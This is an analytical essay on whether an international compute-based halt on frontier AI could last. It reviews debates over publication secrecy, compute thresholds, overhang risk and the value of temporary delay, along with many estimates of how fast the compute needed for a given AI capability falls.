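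This commenter has little faith in regulating algorithms. In an invented example, an Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. The model also seems slightly more intelligent, but standard tests don't detect the improvement. Other companies copy the technique while officials are still discussing it, and months pass before signs of danger reach a president who is busy with other matters. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than half. If efficiency would otherwise triple every year, halving its pace would still allow a 243-fold gain over ten years, which is far too much if most of the progress under Plan A is supposed to come from chips.

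### The dispute over open publication

The main criticism of Plan A is that publishing research might give everyone the means to build superintelligence. One commenter expects the research community to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then achieve little. The commenter quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who thinks the next major advance will come from people experimenting with small models. Byrnes expects that once the advance is public, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence.

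The commenter wants penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, and points out that the United States has restricted research on military radar and nuclear weapons for decades. Under this proposal, only researchers with security clearances would see new methods, and American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. Openness has helped AI advance. For example, Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

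A member of the team replied that the critic had overlooked Plan A's own limits on algorithms. Regulators can ban a dangerous line of research before it produces results, and companies that rely on larger training runs have less need for new methods. Restricting what researchers may say to one another would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, besides the usual drawbacks of limiting speech. The team member was open to stricter rules if governments would support them and someone could reduce these drawbacks. But the critic would ban new models altogether, which would leave far fewer risks for the public to judge.

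Another weakness of shared secrecy is that if officials from both countries watch each other's laboratories, both governments will learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then secretly run it on a small cluster. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable after that, unless each government feared superintelligence enough to refuse to build it even if its rival might. The critic had no real answer and thought extinction would probably follow within three years, but still considered secrecy worthwhile because it delays the discovery.

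The risk Plan A takes by publishing therefore depends on how likely such a discovery is. In thezvi's comment section, a team member replied that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The team member would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into the search. But by the mid-2030s, the scenario has millions or even billions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts. The team relies on monitoring to keep people from using them for secret AI research.

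## The case that a halt only postpones the capability

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and Plan A aims for a delay of about ten years. A more pessimistic view is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls too fast for any halt to be permanent. In that case a halt only postpones the capability, and its value depends on what people do with the delay.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts numbers on this. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he supports efforts to restrain AI. He starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth of their compute would draw level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. In general, if the requirement halves every h years and the rogue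 developer has a fraction r of the leaders' compute, it draws level after

h × log₂(1/r)

years. Because of the logarithm, stricter enforcement brings small returns. Each time governments cut the rogue developer's share by another factor of ten, they gain about 2.2 years. To hold out for twenty years at this rate, they would have to keep it to a billionth of the leaders' compute. If the leaders had trained on 100,000 H100s, that would be a ten-thousandth of one chip.

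The estimate behind these figures has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a hundredth of the compute might need from under three years to almost eight. Carlsmith expects a halt to slow research, which would lengthen h, but AI systems that do research could shorten it again. He doubts that one country could verify a research ban inside another. He points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty that banned it.

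Some improvements would continue even if chips were scarce. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes. Methods that help at any scale were together worth up to 3.5 times more compute, while methods whose benefits depend on scale made the smallest models worse. They conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't prevent it, and that governments must also pay attention to algorithmic research.

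### Compute thresholds as a lasting tool

The same trend weakens laws that regulate models based on their training compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons somewhat overstate the point because they use model size, and a small model can still use a great deal of compute if it trains on enough data.

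Much of the improvement also comes after training, when developers let a model reason at length, search for information or use other software. Hooker cites an estimate of 5-fold to 20-fold gains from some of these techniques, none of which count towards a training threshold. A new architecture could make any threshold irrelevant. Developers can also exploit the definitions. A 2023 American order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could avoid by keeping such data below half of the total.

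Reusing other people's models is another way around the limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Growing budgets also push more models over any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators would have more models to inspect above the threshold while the models below it became more capable.

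Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set automatically at a percentile of the models released each year, and combine it with other measures in an index of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends dynamic thresholds to policymakers. A percentile would suit a regulator who wants to examine each year's most advanced models, but it would not suit a halt. The threshold would rise as models advanced, so a dangerous capability would fall below it once enough developers had it.

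Defenders of compute thresholds claim less for them than a permanent halt would require. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes them as one tool among many, which governments should update and combine with tests of what models can do. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, accepts them as a temporary way to get the largest companies talking to the government, but expects them to fail once regulation imposes real costs. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives the best reason to keep them. It argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. That justifies using a threshold to choose which models to inspect, but a halt also has to stop developers who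 reach the same capability later with less compute.

### Using the delay to build defences

Pilz and colleagues base their policy advice on the same expectation. The largest developers will usually be the first to train a model that can, for example, break into computer networks or help design a pathogen, and the access effect will eventually bring that ability to malicious users. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between the critical period. Overseeing a few large developers lets governments see what is coming while they can still prepare, but it can't prevent the spread.

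Governments would require these developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results. Cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of compute, and could quickly shut down models that were doing harm. During the critical period, governments would also make the abilities less useful to an attacker. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screened their orders, someone who had learned from an AI model how to build a pathogen would still struggle to get the materials. Developers would avoid shortening the critical period by giving responsible researchers controlled access to their models instead of publishing the parameters, which nobody can take back once they are public.

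Some dangerous abilities may need little compute from the start. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use without permission. Similar tools could help design biological weapons. Other abilities may favour attack so heavily that better models don't help defenders enough. A very capable protein model, for instance, might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In these cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to stop the abilities from spreading, perhaps with moratoria on particular lines of research.

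This advice works less well under a halt, because others gradually catch up and the leaders no longer have better models to use for defence. On Carlsmith's figures, a hostile state with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up in a little over two years, though individuals would take much longer. The leaders would do best to spend the early part of a halt on defences that keep working after their lead has gone, such as repaired software and DNA screening.

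None of this would help much against a superintelligence that nobody could control. Pilz and colleagues accept that developers may then have to pause, but they expect a pause to work only while few developers have access to the dangerous capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even that might not fully control the capability's spread.

### The overhang argument

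Some critics, including Nora Belrose in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), think a temporary halt would do its damage when it ended. During a halt, chipmakers keep improving their products and researchers keep finding better methods, but developers are not allowed to use either to train a more capable model. The unused potential builds up into an overhang. When governments lift the halt, developers can apply years of improvements at once, and capability rises faster than it would have without the halt. Researchers then have less time to find and correct each model's faults before a much stronger one arrives. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested systems to help align slightly stronger ones.

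Belrose expects most pauses to leave out hardware, because too many industries use the same chips. If chip price-performance doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A commenter on the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates a 32,000-fold jump after three years: 64-fold from chips, 64-fold from better methods and 8-fold from larger budgets. The chip figure assumes a fourfold gain every year. On Belrose's trend, chips would improve about 2.3-fold in three years, and on Carlsmith's estimate, methods would improve about 23-fold. With the same 8-fold budget increase, the jump would be roughly 400-fold, which is still very large.

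According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. Suppose a halt lasts from 2027 to 2030. In one simple model, developers reach the level they would have had in 2030 almost as soon as it ends. In another, they resume from the 2027 level at the old pace and stay three years behind. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two. A halted company would miss what each training run teaches about doing a larger one, as well as the revenue and talented staff that progress brings in. Larger projects also take longer to prepare, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so nobody could use a 400-fold increase immediately.

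According to the essay against the overhang argument, a halt would also reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, so a smaller overhang would build up. The essay also questions whether a fast rebound would lose any useful time. If the final approach to superintelligence would have taken two years without a halt, an overhang would shorten that period only if developers used up the overhang in less than two years. Several commenters reply that companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and one thinks that a limit on only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem. A halt that also covered research and chip production would leave much less of it.

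There is little historical evidence for this argument. The survey discussed under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found overhang to be uncommon. A commenter suggested the naval treaties that limited battleships between the world wars, after which the tonnage of the US Navy rose almost sixfold from 1940 to 1945. The survey's author looked into this example and judged the records too poor to use. The United States was also at war for most of that period, and would have built many ships even if there had been no treaties.

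Governments could also reduce an overhang by halting chip production. One commenter argues that a five-year delay to a chip factory is much harder to make up afterwards than a delay in software. But the accumulated methods would remain, and on the figures above they account for more of the three-year jump than better chips do. Plan A's exposed data centres are meant to limit the overhang if the deal suddenly collapses, and the two countries would also agree beforehand on a smaller reserve of chips to fall back on. If the halt ends as planned, AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually, or using safety tests for each large training run, instead of having the limit expire on a fixed date. Belrose replies that even a gradual release would be faster than normal progress, and doubts that politicians would manage it carefully.

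### What a temporary halt is worth

Even if no halt can be permanent, a temporary one may be worth having. Carlsmith weighs the reduction in AI risk from each year of delay against the harm of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

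Let d be the yearly fall in the risk from AI, b the yearly risk from other causes, and c the risk added by a sudden jump at the end. A halt of T years then lowers the total risk by about

(d − b) × T − c

Falling costs limit T, but a short halt can still reduce risk overall. If d is one percentage point, b is 0.1 and the halt lasts four and a half years, the risk falls by about four points before subtracting c, so the halt would be harmful only if an overhang added more than that. d would probably shrink over time as researchers ran out of easy improvements. Carlsmith therefore expects the first few years to be the most valuable, and he thinks controls on compute could secure them.

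Belrose disputes that d would be large. She argues that alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that their theories turned out to be of little use. A pause, in her view, would again keep them from studying the most relevant models. She was writing when GPT-4 was the most advanced model. A halt that began now would leave researchers with far stronger models, but they still could not test their methods on the systems they feared most. Carlsmith would therefore let AI systems do alignment research during a halt and have governments approve stronger models in stages. Belrose also fears that the global authority needed to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny, but this objection applies even more to a halt that could last.

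The value of a few years' delay also depends on how long the safety work takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment. They would use a halt to find ways of making people more intelligent, and then leave the problem to those people. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade, unless scientists learned to run copies of human brains on computers. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has much less use for a halt that fails after five years.

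## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls

How soon a halt would fail depends largely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. MIRI's draft treaty assumes it falls threefold a year, and Carlsmith's halving time of eight months gives almost the same rate. Most newer estimates are higher. One of the highest comes from Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, who argued a month after the draft appeared that threefold a year was too low.

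Researchers estimate the rate in two main ways. They can choose a test score, find the successive models that reached it with less training compute than any model before, and draw a line through them. Or they can collect models of many sizes and abilities, fit an equation that relates capability to training compute and release date, and calculate the rate from the equation's constants. Epoch AI calls these methods "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". Both require knowing how much compute went into each model, which companies often keep secret.

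### Early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the first well-known estimate in 2020. They looked for networks that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using less compute. By 2019, developers could match it with 1/44 of the compute, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to a larger set of image classifiers and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year.

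For language models, the usual reference is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their data, which Epoch AI plots in its summary of the study, cover 231 models. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting unseen text) from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and D the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words and word fragments). E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. To this, Ho and colleagues added the year of publication, Y. They replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially from a base year Y₀:

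N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

In this equation, a newer model with the same N and D performs like an older model that was larger and had more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(α′ + β′) each year even if actual compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues found a factor of about three, and Carlsmith's halving time is based on that result. A later calculation with updated data widened the 95% range to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

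The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use software or reason at length before answering. That was reasonable for models released up to 2023, but it excludes much of the improvement since then.

### One scale for many tests

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with this by combining 1,324 scores that 179 models obtained on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model puts the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

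The researchers then related capability to training compute:

C = k log F + b

C is the capability number, F the training compute, and k the amount of capability that extra compute buys. The remaining term, b, represents the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of

e^(Δb / k)

Estimating k is difficult because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and comparing all models can't separate the two effects. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by an estimated factor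 of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect on the estimate. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. Other choices also change the estimate. They got 2.7-fold a year when they estimated k from all the models together, which they expect to give too low a rate, and 20-fold when they estimated the effects of compute and release date in a single regression.

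The main estimate excludes distilled models because it is meant to show how capability depends on the compute in a model's own training run. Scher objects that excluding them makes little sense for catch-up, since followers can and do learn from existing models. Including distilled models made little difference here, giving a rate of about fivefold.

The equation also assumes the same rate of progress at every scale, which is a more serious limitation for studying a halt. Innovations that help more at larger scales would raise k instead of b, and a small covert project would then catch up more slowly than the average rate. The researchers had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

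### Following the cheapest models

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher compared models released from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

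| Index score reached | Yearly fall in compute needed | Record-setting models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 35 | 26-fold | 5 | January to September 2025 |
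| 40 | 16-fold | 6 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 55 | 11-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median of these rates is 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates, giving more weight to thresholds with better data and none to thresholds of 50 or above. That average corresponds to 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60. The compute requirement halves about every three months at 16-fold a year and about every two months at 57-fold.

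Leaving out the threshold of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The first model to reach 45 was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with much less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because anyone had discovered a far better training method in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year at this threshold, which is hard to believe as a measure of progress.

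The same thing can happen with any pair of models released close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that carelessly extrapolating from this pair would give a yearly fall in compute of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. The lines the paper itself drew, which produced the tenfold median mentioned earlier, gave a 300-fold yearly fall for one band of capability and a tenfold fall for another that overlapped it by two-thirds.

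The median is therefore the better guide. Scher also considered earlier studies and estimated overall that the computing power needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

### Two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to train. It learned from about 36 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token, and a 10% allowance covers post-training:

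Qwen2.5-72B: 1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B: 1.1 × 6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The newer model took about an eleventh of the compute and got better results. If the requirement kept falling at that pace, the yearly factor would be

(8.6 / 0.78)^(12 / 7.5) ≈ 47

If the compute needed fell 57-fold a year, an 11-fold fall would take 7.1 months, so the two models fit Scher's higher estimate well. But Scher chose them partly because each used close to the least compute for its capability level when it came out, and one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

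The newer model uses more computing at run time because it reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens in taking the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. By Scher's preferred estimate, the tests cost $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. Some of the newer model's advantage in the tests therefore comes from this extra computing. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, because the base versions of the two models, which had been through pretraining only, also performed about equally well.

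### Objections to the high estimates

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the high rates came mainly from two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Developers can cut compute quickly when they start with a lot of waste. Scher reran the analysis without these models, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The commenter accepted that their claim was wrong, but still considered the method too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter.

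The commenter also suggested measuring separately how fast followers catch up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones. This would help in judging whether a halt could last, because if frontier developers were already efficient when they stopped, a covert project would find fewer easy savings in computing power than the average follower has found.

Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the result, because a method that picks out the models with the lowest compute tends to pick those whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis found a fall of about 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong entries for a couple of models. Scher also had to leave out OpenAI's o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, because there was no good estimate of its training compute. Including it would probably have made the fall at that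 level look slower.

Developers tune models to benchmarks, which may also inflate the rates. They have had more chances to do this with later models, so some of those models' apparent efficiency may come from better preparation for the tests. The index makes this worse by including recent kinds of task, such as operating software over many steps, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. An old model may do badly on these tasks because its developers had different aims.

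*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this kind of tuning by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published their own results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. If companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look more capable on those. The difference was 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier and could easily be due to chance. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units correspond to about a factor of two in compute, and a one-time factor of two would not explain a 16-fold yearly fall. However, the test averages over all models, so it doesn't show whether newer, smaller models are more closely tuned than older ones.

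Run-time reasoning lets a developer replace some training compute with computing after training. Scher doesn't think the run-time cost matters much when the concern is catastrophic misuse. In one study, language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 per success, which is little to a determined attacker. The commenter replied that run-time costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can usefully perform today. Under a halt, a covert project would have to run its model on the same scarce chips it used for training. It would probably have enough chips for long reasoning on a few important tasks, but perhaps not for a large team of AI researchers.

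The statistical estimates have problems too, one of which Anson Ho, first author on both studies, describes in Epoch AI's essay. A model that makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time, which they aren't. If the more skilled laboratories also train the largest models, the equation attributes some of the benefit of their skill to compute. If they use less compute instead, it attributes too little to compute. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Taken literally, that would turn a threefold yearly gain into a gain of about 13%. Ho calls this potentially a devastating objection. Whitfill and two colleagues later estimated the yearly gain themselves and also got threefold, with a range of twofold to 40-fold.

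Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide how much compute each model gets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given test result 12-fold over that period, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 suggests a similar pace, with the cost falling 2.5-fold a year. Both cases leave out post-training and involve far smaller models than a covert project would want to build.

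Another comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose parameters are public. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of twofold to fivefold a year from the compute that earlier GPT models needed to reach different MMLU scores. Ho's best guess in the essay, with post-training included, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Several imperfect methods agree on "several times a year", which persuades Ho that progress is fast, but the essay gives little support to any exact number.

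| Estimate | Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, pretraining only | 1.9-fold | None | 44 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from several studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
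| Scher | Judgment from lines and earlier studies | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The lower two cover only pretraining, while the higher ones include at least some of the gains from post-training. For capabilities near the present frontier, a fall of about tenfold a year therefore seems more plausible than threefold, although the evidence doesn't rule out threefold.

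### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year, someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The critical commenter doubted that the index measured true catch-up, but also made a forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The central figure implies a fall of about 12.7-fold in a year, so the two disagreed less than their exchange suggested.

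The date has passed, but neither of them appears to have published a result. Settling the matter requires a credible compute estimate for the qualifying model that used the least compute. It also requires a score from the same version of the index, because Scher expected the mix of benchmarks to change, and a score of 65 on a harder set would take a more capable model.

Even a clear result would do little to decide between the main estimates. A threefold fall would put the record at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a 60-fold fall would put it at about 6.3 × 10^22, both inside Scher's interval. The commenter's narrower range covers falls of about fourfold to 63-fold, so a result in line with the old threefold trend would count against it.

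### Prices for running models

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, because companies publish what they charge for using their models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to late 2025, calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main analysis used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

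The cost fell about fivefold to tenfold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a mathematics test. The average fall was similar for software engineering, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall. Including models that weren't the best value of their time almost halved these rates.

They measured the cost of a whole test because the price of a token can be misleading. In Scher's data, the price per token at a given index score fell by a median of 37-fold a year. But newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, which cancels out much of the saving.

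Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or buy cheaper chips. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models with public parameters. Any company can offer these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

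This figure describes the cost of using a model, which can fall at a different speed from the cost of training one. By a rule of thumb, a model's parameters grow with the square root of its training compute, while the cost of running it for one token grows in proportion to its parameters. If that rule held over time, and models used the same number of tokens, a threefold fall in running costs would go with a ninefold fall in training compute. But developers can also train a small model for much longer than the rule implies, which makes it cheap to run without saving training compute. Scher treats the price data as a small reason to lower the estimate of catch-up in training.

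The rate varied widely with capability, which may be the more useful result for a halt. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA-Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If training compute followed the same pattern, a covert project would close the gap with the frontier quickly just after a halt, then more slowly as further reductions became harder to find. Scher's thresholds don't show such a clear pattern, and the falling prices may partly reflect competition among companies selling the newest models.

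### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as a step towards shared safety standards. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR.

OpenAI measured how well 13 base models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. It used log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a turning point in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

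This doesn't mean that the catch-up rate rose sevenfold, because the graph shows the loss of successive OpenAI models over time but not the compute that went into each. A lower loss can come from a better method or a larger training run. Measuring catch-up would require knowing how much compute it later took to match an earlier loss.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden change, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and then use the larger computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. The steep part of the graph would then show delayed progress that came all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have considered it.

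The measurements are also open to doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph may not correct for this. OpenAI says the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

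Pretraining loss also misses a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable.

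Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, estimates based on pretraining loss, such as the original threefold figure, leave out about half of the recent gains in capability. A covert project could use the methods behind those gains without a larger pretraining run.

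## Whether efficiency gains would continue after the frontier stopped

Researchers measured all of these rates while developers were training ever larger models, spending more on experiments and releasing better models for others to learn from. A halt would end all three trends. If past efficiency gains depended on them, a covert project would catch up much more slowly than the measured rates suggest. If the gains came mainly from cheap experiments and better data, they could continue for years.

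### Gains that grow with scale

The best evidence that efficiency depends on growth comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Because the gains overlapped, all the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at the smallest scale, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for other advances, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

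To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A is a constant, and α describes how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to

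C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

so each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent innovation. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth an estimated 352-fold.

The other large gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training data. The early rules led them to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting this made little difference in small runs, but it improved efficiency 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget. All other changes together contributed a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

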